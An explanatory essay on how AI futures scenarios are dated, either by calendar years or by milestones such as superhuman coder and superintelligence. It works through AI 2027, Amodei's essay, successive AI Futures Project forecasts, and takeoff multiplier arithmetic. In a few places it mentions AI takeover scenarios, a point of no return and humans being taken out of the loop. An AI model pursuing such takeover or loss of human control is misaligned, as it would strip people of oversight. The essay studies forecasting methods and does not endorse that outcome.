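# Calendar Dates and Milestones as Clocks in AI Futures Scenarios

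## Two ways of telling time in an AI scenario

An AI futures scenario is a detailed story of one way advanced artificial intelligence could develop and change the world. Governments, research groups and heads of AI companies write them, some as forecasts and some as exercises for planners. A calendar-dated scenario assigns events to named months or years, such as a company building a certain AI system in March 2027. A milestone-indexed scenario measures time from an event, the starting milestone, whenever it happens. For example, medicine changes beyond recognition within ten years of the first AI that outperforms Nobel laureates.

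### Scenarios and forecasts

A scenario can be useful without being a prediction. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), written for British policymakers, sets out five stories. In "Slow Burn", AI progress slows and the economy gains little. In "Take-Off", AI outperforms human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and developers neglect safety as they race each other. The office built the stories by combining six uncertainties, including how fast AI improves, how widely people adopt it and how far governments cooperate. It calls the stories "not predictions" and doesn't give their likelihoods. An official can test a draft policy against all five to see where it fails.

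A probability forecast gives the odds of an outcome by various dates, without telling a story of how it comes about. Eli Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, a research group, made one in the group's *AI Futures Model* (2025) for the full automation of coding at a leading AI company. He put the chance at 10% by mid-2027, 50% by mid-2032 and 90% by 2085. His 90% date is more than fifty years after his 50% date, which is only five years after his 10% date.

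In a forecast as lopsided as that, the mode (the single most likely year) and the median (the date by which the chance of arrival reaches 50%) can be years apart. Suppose a forecaster puts 18% on 2027, 14% on 2028, 11% on 2029 and 8% on 2030, and spreads the other 49% thinly over later decades. Her mode is 2027, even though she gives a later arrival an 82% chance. Her median is 2030, the year the running total (18, 32, 43, 51) passes 50%.

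In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) tried to write a story that was also a forecast. They called it their best guess and gave "predictive accuracy" as their goal, while conceding that it showed one of many possible futures. In November 2025 they clarified in a note that 2027, the year in the title, had been their modal year for the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches humans across the board. Their medians had been "somewhat longer".

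*Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland on Their AI 2027 Report* (Frazier, Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2025), a podcast from the legal publication Lawfare, discusses why a forecaster would write a story instead of only giving odds. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who directs the AI Futures Project, called the work a "scenario forecast" that complements trend extrapolation and betting. He mainly argued that a vague expectation often turns out to be incoherent once someone writes it down step by step. He and Lifland had run workshops in which people spent a couple of hours writing out the next few decades of AI. Several participants described rapid advances in the near term, left the next fifteen years blank, and then described superintelligence. When they saw the gap, they decided they could not justify it and shortened their timelines.

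*AI 2027* relies on combining a story with odds, which not everyone thinks can work. Tetlock and Scoblic (2021), in *Can We Reconcile Narrativist and Probabilistic Modes of Thinking?*, described scenario planners as people who think there are too many possible futures to judge anything but plausibility, and forecasters as people who think they can calculate odds. Tetlock and Scoblic would combine the two methods. Several commentators doubted that this works under deep uncertainty, where there may be no odds to calculate, and the Government Office for Science takes a similar view when explaining why it uses scenarios.

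The year attached to a scenario may be a guess (2027), a target (2040) or just the horizon that planners chose (2030, in the British case), so a precise date does not make a scenario a forecast. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, is "a recommendation, not a prediction". In it, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040. Without their intervention, it would have arrived in 2030.

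### The calendar and the milestone side by side

The chapter headings of *AI 2027* begin with "Mid 2025" and "Late 2025", divide 2026 into thirds, and advance month by month from January 2027. The story follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain. In the March 2027 chapter, its newest system, Agent-3, becomes a superhuman coder. OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of it, a workforce equal to 50,000 of the best human coders working at thirty times normal speed.

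The headings cover shorter periods as events crowd together, but the writers become less confident. They regard their account of 2025 and 2026 as much better grounded than what follows, and think the developments of 2027 could plausibly go up to about five times slower or faster. The single-month headings therefore cover the period the writers know least about, so a heading like "March 2027" does not imply precise knowledge.

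Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, measured time from a milestone in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay about the good that AI could do. He defined what he calls powerful AI and then described the five to ten years after it arrives, without giving calendar dates for events in that period. His definition marks "the threshold at which the 5-10 year clock starts counting". Powerful AI is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields. It can use a computer as a remote worker does, carry out tasks lasting days or weeks by itself, and run in millions of copies at ten to a hundred times human speed. Amodei thought it could come as early as 2026 but might take much longer, and he set aside the question of when it would arrive.

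A single project can also use both clocks. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), a technical supplement to *AI 2027*, takes the arrival of a superhuman coder in March 2027 as given and estimates only how long the later steps would take. Someone who expects the superhuman coder in 2030 can reject the scenario's dates and still find the estimated intervals worth debating.

### Timelines, takeoff and the milestones

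Forecasters use "timelines" to mean their expectations of when AI will reach a given capability. "Takeoff" is the period between AI that automates coding or research and AI far beyond human ability, and people disagree about how long it will last. Someone with long timelines may still expect a fast takeoff, such as one that starts in fifteen years and is over within a year.

Most of the milestones in this literature come from the AI Futures Project.

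| Milestone | In plain words |
|---|---|
| Superhuman coder (SC) | AI that does the coding in AI research as well as the best human, but faster and in many copies |
| Automated Coder (AC) | AI so useful for coding that a company would sooner lose its human software engineers than give it up |
| Superhuman AI researcher (SAR) | AI that can do the whole job of the best human AI researchers |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | AI better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
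| Superintelligence (ASI) | AI much better than the best humans at every cognitive task |

The automated coder (AC) milestone replaced the superhuman coder (SC) milestone and changed the test an AI system had to meet. Under Kokotajlo and Lifland's 2025 definition, a system counted as an SC if a company could use 5% of its computing power to run thirty times as many AI agents as it had human researchers, with each agent finishing coding tasks thirty times as fast as the company's best coder. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) instead described AC as the point at which the company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering, which a manager could judge without measuring anything.

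The definition of SAR also changed. In 2025 it meant the best human researcher's skill at thirty times the speed, with thirty times as many agents as the company had researchers. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) puts it roughly at the point where a company would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on automated ones than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. The two definitions overlap but could be met in different months, so comparing a 2025 forecast of SAR with a 2026 one takes some care.

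The AI Futures Project defines an ASI as an AI that is better than the best professional in a field by twice the gap in ability between that person and the median professional, at virtually every cognitive task. A TED-AI only has to match the top experts across the same range of tasks. Lifland and colleagues describe this as the ability to automate all white-collar work.

On the podcast with Frazier and colleagues, Kokotajlo asked separately how long it will be until some company has a superhuman coder, and how long from that point until some company has a superhuman AI researcher. Only the first question starts from today's date.

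### Why the count usually begins with automated AI research

AI that does AI research would make the next AI arrive sooner, because better systems speed up the research that produces their successors. AI that writes good novels or diagnoses rare diseases could change a great deal, but it would not by itself have this effect. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain concentrates on automating AI research for commercial and military reasons, since the more of its research it automates, the faster it can pull away from American rivals and from China.

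On the same podcast, Lifland divided the research into two skills. One is choosing which experiments to run and interpreting the results, which forecasters call research taste. The other is writing the code and getting the experiments working. A superhuman coder takes over the coding, but researchers still wait for experiments to finish and argue about what to try next. Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed that a superhuman coder would make coding about a hundred times faster but overall AI software progress only about five times faster. A superhuman AI researcher also has research taste, so it can do the research without humans.

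Forecasters use an AI R&D progress multiplier to express how many times faster AI software improves with AI's help than it would with humans alone. At a multiplier of 1.5, a company makes as much progress in one week as it otherwise would in a week and a half. The multiplier covers better algorithms and training methods but not gains from buying more chips. It is relative to the speed of human research, which can slow down over time. *AI 2027* gives an example in which the cost of training a model of a given quality halves every year under human research. With a multiplier of 100, it would at first halve every 3.65 days. But if human researchers would have run into diminishing returns after five to ten years, the AI researchers would run into them after 18 to 37 days.

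An enormous multiplier does not guarantee an enormous takeoff. In the AI Futures Project's simulations, some runs go from SAR to ASI within months, while in others the acceleration fades and further progress has to wait for more computing power. The outcome depends largely on whether AI's research taste improves faster than new ideas become harder to find. Amodei, whose starting milestone is an all-round scientist rather than specifically an AI researcher, also expects delays that even a very clever scientist could not avoid, because cells need time to grow and clinical trials take years.

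A scenario writer can extend trends in calendar time up to the automation of research, because mostly human researchers produced those trends. After that, the pace depends on what the AI itself can do, so the earlier trends are a less reliable guide. This makes the automation of research a natural place to switch from calendar dates to milestones.

### Time until what?

"How long do we have?" has no answer until the speaker says what is coming. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, listed six things that people may be counting down to:

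- an AI system with particular capabilities;
- some impact in the physical world;
- a point of no return, after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome in practice;
- the takeover of AI research by AI, with humans functionally out of the loop;
- a visible takeover, with AI clearly in charge;
- the death of every human being.

Years could separate these events, and some of them might never happen. Some would also be harder to date than others. A company can announce a capability, but a point of no return might pass unnoticed. Mowshowitz expects the loss of control to be gradual, though he still finds it useful to speak of a point. Amodei's essay starts from one kind of event, a capability, and describes another kind, impacts in the world.

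Even when a forecast covers only capabilities, its date can move by decades depending on how the milestone is defined. In a 2023 survey of AI academics that the AI Futures Project cites, the median date for AGI was 2047 under one definition and 2116 under another. Answers also shifted a good deal depending on whether respondents gave the probability of a milestone by a given year or the year that matched a given probability.

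The newest forecasts also have to be compared by milestone. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues all judged that SAR would probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slowed development, but they gave TED-AI only a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. A week later, Mowshowitz put the chance of SAR in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He and the forecasters disagree by less than a headline about "superintelligence in 2027" would suggest, and readers can tell how much only because both named the milestone.

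AI 2027 forecasts a superhuman coder in March 2027, so anyone will be able to check that forecast against events when the date arrives. Amodei's "Machines of Loving Grace" counts its five to ten years from the point when people agree that powerful AI has arrived, so no calendar date alone can show that it is late. This may make the essay harder to prove wrong, or it may only mean that the essay needs a different kind of test. A dated scenario may go stale within a year of publication, but an undated one may not last any better if the definition of its milestone keeps changing. It is also unclear which clock misleads people more, since many will remember little besides a title, and how each clock affects the scenario itself and the plans that governments and companies draw from it.

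## How a scenario gets its dates and how they go stale

### Writing forward from the present

The writer of a calendar-dated scenario usually starts in the present and works forward. She writes down what she expects in the first period, then assumes it happened and asks what would follow. Kokotajlo worked this way in August 2021, when he wrote *What 2026 looks like* for a workshop on stories about the future. He wrote a history of 2022, then a history of 2023 that assumed the first was true, and continued year by year to 2026. He complained that most authors choose an ending first and arrange the events to reach it. He also wanted more detail than earlier stories offered. He found the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano's stories of AI catastrophe helpful, but they had no dates or durations and hardly any numbers.

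In a story built like this, each year depends on the guesses before it. In Kokotajlo's scenario, in 2025 AI matches human experts at Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation, and in 2026 companies use the same technology to make AI assistants that finally work. AI actually first beat humans at Diplomacy in 2022, and companies instead got working assistants by training models on mathematics, coding and web research. The assistants still came roughly when he expected. He told Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, that he "kind of got lucky" with the exact years.

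He had meant to finish the story, and in his unfinished draft of 2027, AI takes over the world. He stopped at 2026 because he found takeover difficult and confusing to write about and wanted to get the earlier years online. In a 2025 note that Manuel reposted on the Effective Altruism Forum, he admitted that he had "chickened out".

When Kokotajlo wrote the essay, his median for advanced AI was about 2029, but his draft put takeover in 2027. He reached that date because the events he had written for 2026 seemed to lead there, not because he had chosen it in advance. He later suspected that many readers who thought advanced AI was twenty or more years away had found the published chapters reasonable without noticing how close to takeover they ended.

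*AI 2027* used the same method with more people and more rewriting. The team wrote the period up to mid-2025, then the next one, and so on until they reached an ending, then scrapped the whole draft and started again. They drew on comments from more than 100 people and on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which players act out the decisions of governments and companies. They had no particular ending in mind. After finishing the ending in which the companies keep racing, they wrote a more hopeful branch from roughly the same premises, and that also went through several versions.

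Writing a scenario step by step tends to leave out surprises. Lifland gave an example in AXRP's *50 - Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, a 2026 episode of a podcast about AI safety research. Suppose every month has a 3% chance of some wild event. A writer who always picks the most likely outcome for each month will produce a story with no wild events, yet the chance of at least one over the 33 months from April 2025 to December 2027 is about 63%. Lifland thought he and his colleagues had probably included too few wild events.

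A scenario can leave out delays in the same way. A builder who adds up the stages of a kitchen renovation may get eight weeks and still expect the job to take twelve, because something usually goes wrong and he can't say in advance what. A scenario that lists only the stages will likewise tend to give dates that are too early, even if its estimate for each stage is reasonable.

### How 2027 became the year

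Lifland made the first draft of what became *AI 2027* in early 2024, with some help from Kokotajlo, whose median forecast for AGI was then 2027. Kokotajlo thought that AI systems were already very good at most things except long tasks, which require planning and noticing and correcting mistakes over many steps. Companies had done little training on such tasks, and he guessed that scaling it up by a few orders of magnitude might be enough. He also could not think of a benchmark that AI would fail to master by 2027 if trends continued.

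In February 2025, two months before publication, Kokotajlo moved his median to 2028. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) quotes the main reason he gave at the time. He was convinced by an argument that Lifland and another forecaster, Nikola Jurkovic, had been working on, which estimates when AI will master certain research tests and then adds time for the gap between tests and real work. He also suspected that a recent slowdown in one kind of AI training had already shaped his intuitions.

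By then the team had a nearly finished story, and they left its dates unchanged. Scott Alexander, the blogger who rewrote the drafts to make them more engaging, explained why in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* (2025), subtitled "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". The year 2027 was still Kokotajlo's modal prediction, and it would have been "annoying to change". Lifland similarly said on AXRP that the team could adjust the figures for computing power without disturbing much, but that moving the takeoff to 2028 or 2029, or making it twice as fast or slow, would have taken a great deal of work. A takeoff in 2028, for instance, would coincide with an American presidential election.

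The technical forecasts published alongside the story mostly didn't set its dates. The forecast of computing power came early, and the team used its numbers in the scenario. The takeoff forecast helped them space out the milestones. But they worked on the timelines forecast later, and Lifland described it as mainly an explanation of their reasoning. Its two versions gave medians of 2027 and 2028 for a superhuman coder, while his own median was 2030 because he thought the model might be wrong or leave something out.

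At publication, Lifland's median for AGI was 2031, and Alexander's was also later than the scenario's date. One co-author said that the scenario was meant to present Kokotajlo's view instead of a blend, and that the others went along because they found 2027 plausible and close to the most likely year. The same co-author thought writers could fairly use any year between roughly the 15th and 85th percentiles of a forecast if they were open about it, but accepted that pushing for a compromise would have been reasonable. Alexander suggested treating the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning about a one in five chance of things going at least that fast.

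A critic objected that 2029 or 2030 would have startled the public just as much and kept the scenario relevant for longer. But someone who sees a serious danger of an early arrival has good reason to describe that case, even if it is less likely than not. This reasoning justifies the dates in the chapters better than the year in the title, which appears without explanation.

The team surveyed its members to choose a title. Kokotajlo's favourite was "What 2027 Looks Like", a nod to his 2021 essay, followed by "Crunchtime 2027" and "What Superintelligence Looks Like". He had argued for the last of these until the others persuaded him that the title should be short and include "27", so he used it as an unofficial subtitle instead. He now thinks it was the only one of the three that would have been better than *AI 2027*. It was also flawed, since only about seven paragraphs of the scenario describe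 superintelligence. Its proposed web address still included 2027.

### Why the likeliest year comes before the median

The wait for a milestone can't be shorter than zero but can last for decades, so a forecaster's most likely date usually falls before her median date. A hypothetical example shows how far apart the two can be.

Suppose that in April 2025 a forecaster thinks there is an even chance of AGI within 3.5 years. Her uncertainty follows a lognormal distribution, which means that the logarithm of the wait follows a bell curve. The chance of waiting more than twice the median is then the same as the chance of waiting less than half of it. She sets the spread of the curve, σ (sigma), at 0.6, which puts about two-thirds of the probability between 1.9 and 6.4 years. Her two dates are:

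- median = 3.5 years, or October 2028;
- mode = 3.5 × e^(−σ²) = 3.5 × e^(−0.36) ≈ 2.4 years, or September 2027.

Her forecast for each calendar year looks like this:

| Year | Chance of arrival in that year | Chance of arrival by the end of it |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 (from April) | under 1% | under 1% |
| 2026 | 12% | 12% |
| 2027 | 22% | 34% |
| 2028 | 20% | 54% |
| 2029 | 15% | 69% |
| 2030 | 10% | 80% |
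| After 2030 | 20% | |

She considers 2027 the most likely single year for AGI, yet she thinks there is a 66% chance that it will come later. A scenario she set in 2027 would therefore use her best guess at the year but would probably be too early. Because 2028 is only two percentage points less likely, a small change of mind could also change her modal year and the title of any scenario she named after it.

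The mode also depends on how unsure she is. If she keeps the same median, narrowing σ to 0.3 moves the mode to June 2028, and widening σ to 1 moves it to July 2026. If two forecasters share a median and each writes a scenario around their mode, the less certain forecaster's scenario will have the earlier date and look like the bolder prediction.

Time alone will also shift her forecast. If 2026 ends without AGI, she has to spread the 12% she had placed on 2025 and 2026 over the remaining years, which moves her median from October 2028 to about February 2029.

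### How the authors' estimates moved

Kokotajlo and Lifland had each moved their real forecasts much further, by decades, before they began *AI 2027*. In 2018 Kokotajlo gave a 30% chance of human-level AI by 2040, from which the AI Futures Project infers a median of about 2070. By 2021 his median was 2029. Lifland's median was 2060 in 2021 and 2050 a year later, after he had badly underestimated AI's progress on two benchmarks.

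The table below shows their medians from the first draft to August 2026. AGI here has the same definition as TED-AI. AC stands for Automated Coder, an earlier milestone, so its dates don't continue the AGI series.

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | AGI | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | AGI | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | AGI | end of 2029 | 2033 |
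| November 2025 | AGI | about 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | AGI | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| January 2026 | AC | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | AC | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | AC | November 2027 | January 2030 |

While writing the scenario, Kokotajlo moved his median date one year later and Lifland moved his seven years earlier. After publication, both moved their medians later. Lifland added two years in July 2025, when the team corrected its timelines model and new evidence suggested that AI tools were slowing some programmers down. He added another two in November because of early results from the AI Futures Model. The AI Futures Project released that model in December, and its forecast for the full automation of coding was about three to five years later than those of the models published with *AI 2027*. This was in large part because the team now expected AI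 to speed up research less before coding was fully automated.

In 2026 the forecasts reversed direction and moved earlier. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures how long the coding tasks that AI can complete take a skilled human. By April, Kokotajlo had cut his estimate of the doubling time for this task length from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland had cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo had also been assuming that an Automated Coder would need to complete three-year tasks 80% of the time. He reduced that to one-year tasks because Claude Opus 4.6, a model from Anthropic, had impressed him. The AI Futures Project reported that both men's TED-AI medians had moved about a year and a half earlier. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) had estimated in February that events were moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace, which gave these revisions some support.

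A calculation from August 2026 shows why such dates move so easily. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) starts with coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. An uplift of 1 means no help, so the calculation tracks uplift minus 1. Kokotajlo's median guesses were that uplift stood at 2, that uplift minus 1 doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. Uplift minus 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028.

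Each of those inputs is debatable. Surveys of Anthropic's employees suggested a doubling time of about 3.6 months, which would bring the date forward to November 2027. The employees also reported an average uplift of 4, which gives September 2027 with the original doubling time. METR's study found an uplift of between 1.04 and 1.2, though METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Starting from 1.2 gives May 2029. The estimate of how useful AI is today can therefore move the date by twenty months on its own.

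Kokotajlo was reassured that two other methods, based on AI companies' revenue and on METR's task lengths, gave him similar dates. His final forecast for the Automated Coder ran from January 2027 (10%) to April 2030 (90%). Lifland's 10% date was five months later, in June 2027, but his 90% date was about forty years later, in October 2070.

In August, the AI Futures Project also changed the question it was forecasting. It admitted that it had not made clear whether its dates allowed for governments slowing AI down. From then on, its forecasts assumed that progress would go as fast as was technically feasible. A forecaster who had previously allowed for some regulation would now give an earlier date without having learned anything new about AI, so comparing forecasts from before and after the change requires some care.

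### The November 2026 forecast

The authors revised their forecasts again less than three months later. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) before 2029 at 50%. By 10 November, Lifland and colleagues all expected SAR in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. The biggest reason was a METR report on how much AI was already speeding up progress at Anthropic. Even the most aggressive version of their August model had put the chance of such a large speed-up by then below 4%.

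The new evidence gave different dates depending on the method. Extending the recent trend in AI's research taste gave July or September 2027, depending on the treatment of uncertainty. Extending the share of research tasks that Anthropic had automated gave late 2027, and extending workers' own reports of how much AI helped them gave mid-2028. The runs of the AI Futures Model that matched METR's estimate gave a median of February 2027. Requiring the runs to match an estimate for May 2026 as well moved the dates later.

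The results cluster around 2027, but much of the evidence comes from a single company, so the various methods are less independent than they seem. Lifland and colleagues published quickly because they thought the matter was urgent, and they warned that their modelling might contain errors. They could not say for certain why the earlier model had been wrong.

Mowshowitz thought many people were correcting an old mistake. He argued that Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing their internal pace for some time, and that forecasters should have made a large part of this change months earlier. If he is right, some of the jump between August and November happened because forecasters accepted the evidence late, and AI itself changed less abruptly than their dates did.

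The chapters of *AI 2027* stayed the same throughout. In April 2025 the scenario's date for AGI was a year earlier than Kokotajlo's median, and by January 2026 it was more than three years earlier. Calling the scenario out of date that month would have matched his view. By August his median for the Automated Coder had moved two years earlier, into 2027, and in November the whole team expected SAR in 2027. The criticism then no longer matched their views, at least for those two milestones. This doesn't establish that 2027 is right. The team's forecast moved away from a fixed date and then back towards it, and it could move away again.

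### Keeping a date current

Kokotajlo and his co-authors have left the story alone and published corrections alongside it, rather than rewriting the scenario whenever the forecast changes. They wanted people to be able to look back years later and judge who had been right, which is impossible if the predictions keep changing.

The simplest correction is the note about the mode and medians of their forecasts that the authors added to the foreword of *AI 2027* on 22 November 2025, more than seven months after publication. The note doesn't reach people who only hear the scenario's title, and it can also go stale. It links to the authors' "latest forecasts", but that link still pointed to estimates from January after they had published new ones in April and added a link to *AI 2040*, which came out in July 2026.

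Regular updates deal with that problem if they arrive on time. In April 2026 the AI Futures Project tentatively planned to publish one every quarter. Work on *AI 2040* and other projects delayed the second-quarter update until mid-August, so the group called it "Q2.5" and the next one "Q3.5". Even if the updates had been on schedule, readers would have had only August's dates until November, and by then the group no longer believed them.

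Updates are also less useful when they feature different milestones. The Clarifying post concentrated on AGI, the April and August updates on the Automated Coder, and the November one on SAR. Someone who read only the headline dates could mistake a change of milestone for a revised forecast. The group partly solved this by continuing its chart of AGI medians in April and August. Forecasts are much easier to compare when the forecaster reports the same milestone every time.

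Readers can adjust the AI Futures Model online, replacing an assumption they reject to see what date follows, but most people will see only the default. The website at first displayed results based on Lifland's inputs, which several newspapers mistook for Kokotajlo's view, and the AI Futures Project then changed the default to Kokotajlo's. The displayed date came from running the model once with every input at its median value, so it was neither a mode nor a median. Such a run can give a noticeably different date from the median of many runs with varied inputs. The model also produces only dates and quantities, so someone who enters slower progress and gets 2031 still has no account of what governments, rival companies and the public would be doing then.

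Several scenarios set in different years would provide that account. The forecaster in the lognormal example could set one story in May 2027, another in October 2028 and a third in January 2031, the dates by which she thinks AGI has a 20%, 50% and 80% chance of arriving. If her forecast then moved by a year or two, one of the stories would probably still be close to the new forecast, and nobody could mistake a single year for her prediction.

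The drawback is that scenarios take a lot of work to write. *AI 2027* took more than a year, with three people working on it full time by the end, and the team found even changing the date too much work. They offered thousands of dollars in prizes for other people's alternative scenarios. Their own *AI 2040* gives another year, 2030, when superintelligence would have arrived in that story if governments had not intervened. But they wrote it more than a year after *AI 2027* and for a different purpose, so the two years are not a range that they held at any one time. Four months after they published *AI 2040*, they estimated that SAR was likely in 2027, so 2030 was starting to look late.

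## How a scenario counts from a milestone

A milestone-indexed scenario has a starting milestone, later milestones in a fixed order, and a length of time for each step. A surgeon's advice about recovery is similar. She can tell a patient to expect to walk the day after an operation, return to a desk job after three weeks and drive after six, even if the hospital hasn't set a date. If the hospital postpones the operation by a month, her advice stays the same.

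A scenario that counts from a milestone can stay the same when its writer changes her mind about when AI will automate research, as the *AI 2027* team did repeatedly in 2025 and 2026. But she has to estimate how long steps that nobody has yet seen will take, and describe the starting milestone clearly enough for people to recognise it.

### The ladder in AI 2027's takeoff forecast

In the takeoff forecast for *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed a superhuman coder (SC) in March 2027 and estimated the time to three later milestones: a superhuman AI researcher (SAR), a superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) and artificial superintelligence (ASI). Measured in doublings of skill, the gap between a SIAR and a company's best human researcher is twice the gap between that researcher and the median one. If the best researcher is worth three median ones, a SIAR is worth nine of the best.

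They also assumed that the company's computing power stops growing once it has an SC. They wanted to know how far better software alone could take it, because a company can use a new algorithm almost at once but needs a long time to mass-produce a new chip.

Each step from one milestone to the next has two estimates. The first is how long human researchers would need to complete the step without help from AI. The second is how much AI would speed them up, expressed as the AI R&D progress multiplier.

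### How they estimated the multiplier

To define the multiplier, Kokotajlo and Lifland compared the leading AI company with an imagined version of it that doesn't use AI to improve its algorithms. They gave the imagined company a fixed, projected number of staff. Otherwise a real company could raise its multiplier just by firing its human researchers, which would make the imagined company slower.

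Their estimates were 5 for an SC, 25 for a SAR, 250 for a SIAR and 2,000 for an ASI.

They reached the first figure by listing what a company could do with nearly unlimited coding labour. It could concentrate its chips on the most urgent project (a gain of 1.5 to 3 times), run smaller experiments (1.2 to 2), waste less computing power on bugs (1.2 to 2) and test more things in each experiment (1.1 to 1.5). They reduced the estimate by up to a fifth because copies of one AI would share blind spots. The product of these guesses was 5.8, and they settled on 5.

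When they extended the same list to a SAR, they got 417, which they thought was too high. They preferred two methods that relied on surveys. For one, they imagined everyone in the company working thirty times as fast, which would leave only a thirtieth of the computing power for each hour of thought. They guessed that this shortage would cut the gain from 30 to about 7, though their formula gives about 8. They then added gains for having thirty times as many workers, all as good as the best human, and subtracted something for the lack of variety. This method gave 26, and the other survey method gave 24.

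The agreement between 26 and 24 is less reassuring because both methods use the same guess that making every researcher as good as the best would speed up progress 2.5 times. That guess came partly from a survey of eight friends who worked or had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Kokotajlo and Lifland also acknowledged that the implausible 417 was a reason to suspect their figure for the SC was too high.

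The same eight people supplied the main evidence for the SIAR. Their median estimate was that a company would progress 3.25 times as fast if all its researchers had the best person's research taste rather than the median person's. A SIAR is two such jumps above a SAR, so Kokotajlo and Lifland multiplied 25 by 3.25 twice and rounded to 250. For an ASI they multiplied again, by roughly eight.

Some critics think the slowest part of research sets a low limit on these numbers. If gathering data from people takes 10% of researchers' time and AI can't speed it up, they argue, research as a whole can't go more than ten times as fast. Kokotajlo and Lifland replied that AI can also choose better experiments. A company that picks experiments twice as valuable will progress twice as fast, even if each one takes just as long.

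### How long humans would need alone

For the step from SC to SAR, Kokotajlo and Lifland considered four possibilities:

- The first SC is already a SAR (15%), so the step takes no time. People are bad at guessing which skills will turn out to be hard to automate.
- The AI needs new training tasks that cost no more computing power than the old ones (25%). Humans would need about two years.
- The new training tasks need much more computing power, so researchers first have to make training more efficient (30%). Humans would need about five years.
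- Researchers have to solve a scientific problem, such as how to make AI learn from less data (30%). This would also take about five years.

They combined these into a 15% chance of zero and otherwise a median of four years, with an 80% range of 1.5 to 10.

For the later steps, they assumed diminishing returns. They estimated that the field will have accumulated about ten years of research, measured at the 2025 rate, by the time AI matches a median researcher. Suppose humans would need five more years to get from there to a SAR. The total would then grow by half, from 10 to 15. The step from a SAR to a SIAR is twice as large, so the total has to grow by half two more times, from 15 to 22.5 and then to 33.75. That takes another 18.75 years, close to their median estimate of 19. A similar calculation gave a median of 95 years for the last step, to ASI.

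These figures depend heavily on how fast returns diminish. Forecasters use r for the number of times the value of AI's research labour doubles when total research effort doubles once. Each doubling comes sooner than the one before if r is above 1, even without new chips, while software progress slows down if r is below 1. Kokotajlo and Lifland's central case implies an r of about 4. Tom Davidson, whose earlier model they adapted, used 2 in 2022 and later lowered his estimate to 1.2.

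They disagreed with Davidson mainly about what to measure. He measured how much less computing power a newer algorithm needs to match an older one. They thought this missed the new things that better algorithms make possible, and compared the older algorithms to the chess champion Magnus Carlsen, who could study for billions of years without matching the best chess engine. Their argument supports a higher r than efficiency data alone would give, but not a specific value.

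### From human years to calendar months

If the multiplier stayed at its starting value throughout each step, the three steps would take 4/5, 19/25 and 95/250 of a year, or almost two years in total. But AI keeps improving during a step, so the later part goes faster. Suppose the multiplier rises smoothly from a to b while the company does H years of human-only work, growing by the same percentage for each equal portion of the work. The step then takes:

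time = (H/a) × (1 − a/b) / ln(b/a)

The first part, H/a, is how long the step would take at the starting speed, and the rest of the formula shortens that time to account for speeding up along the way. For the step from SC to SAR, the formula gives (4/5) × (1 − 5/25) / ln 5, or about 0.40 years.

| Step | Human-only time | Multiplier rises from | Time by the formula | Median in the authors' simulation |
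|---|---|---|---|---|
| SC to SAR | 4 years | 5 to 25 | 0.40 years | 0.3 years |
| SAR to SIAR | 19 years | 25 to 250 | 0.30 years | 0.3 years |
| SIAR to ASI | 95 years | 250 to 2,000 | 0.16 years | 0.16 years |

Added together, the steps take about ten months, in which the company does 118 years' worth of human research.

The formula simplifies Kokotajlo and Lifland's simulation, which drew the human-only times from wide distributions. They explained in a footnote that the multiplier rises exponentially within a step, but they also described it as rising "over time", which could mean that it grows by the same percentage each month instead of with each portion of the work. Monthly growth would shorten the total to seven and a half months. Their published results match the formula better. They gave a 90th percentile of 0.95 years for the step from SC to SAR. The formula gives about the same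 figure, while the monthly version gives less than 0.8 years.

The formula gives 0.40 years for that step, higher than their 0.3, because it ignores the 15% chance that the step takes no time. Including that chance lowers the median to about 0.34.

Their simulation had median dates of July 2027 for the SAR, November 2027 for the SIAR and April 2028 for the ASI. The last date is thirteen months after the SC, three months more than the sum in the table. The total tends to be longer than the sum of the separate medians because a step can take years longer than expected but can finish only a few months early. In the scenario itself, ASI arrives in December 2027, nine months after the SC, because the team had fixed the story's dates before making its last changes to the forecast.

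### How uncertain the steps are

Even if an SC were certain to arrive in March 2027, Kokotajlo and Lifland's 80% range for ASI would run from June 2027 to after 2100.

| Milestone | 80% range for its date | 80% range for the human-only time to the next milestone |
|---|---|---|
| SAR | March 2027 to March 2028 | 2.3 to 380 years |
| SIAR | May 2027 to 2034 | 2.4 to 1,000,000 years |
| ASI | June 2027 to after 2100 | |

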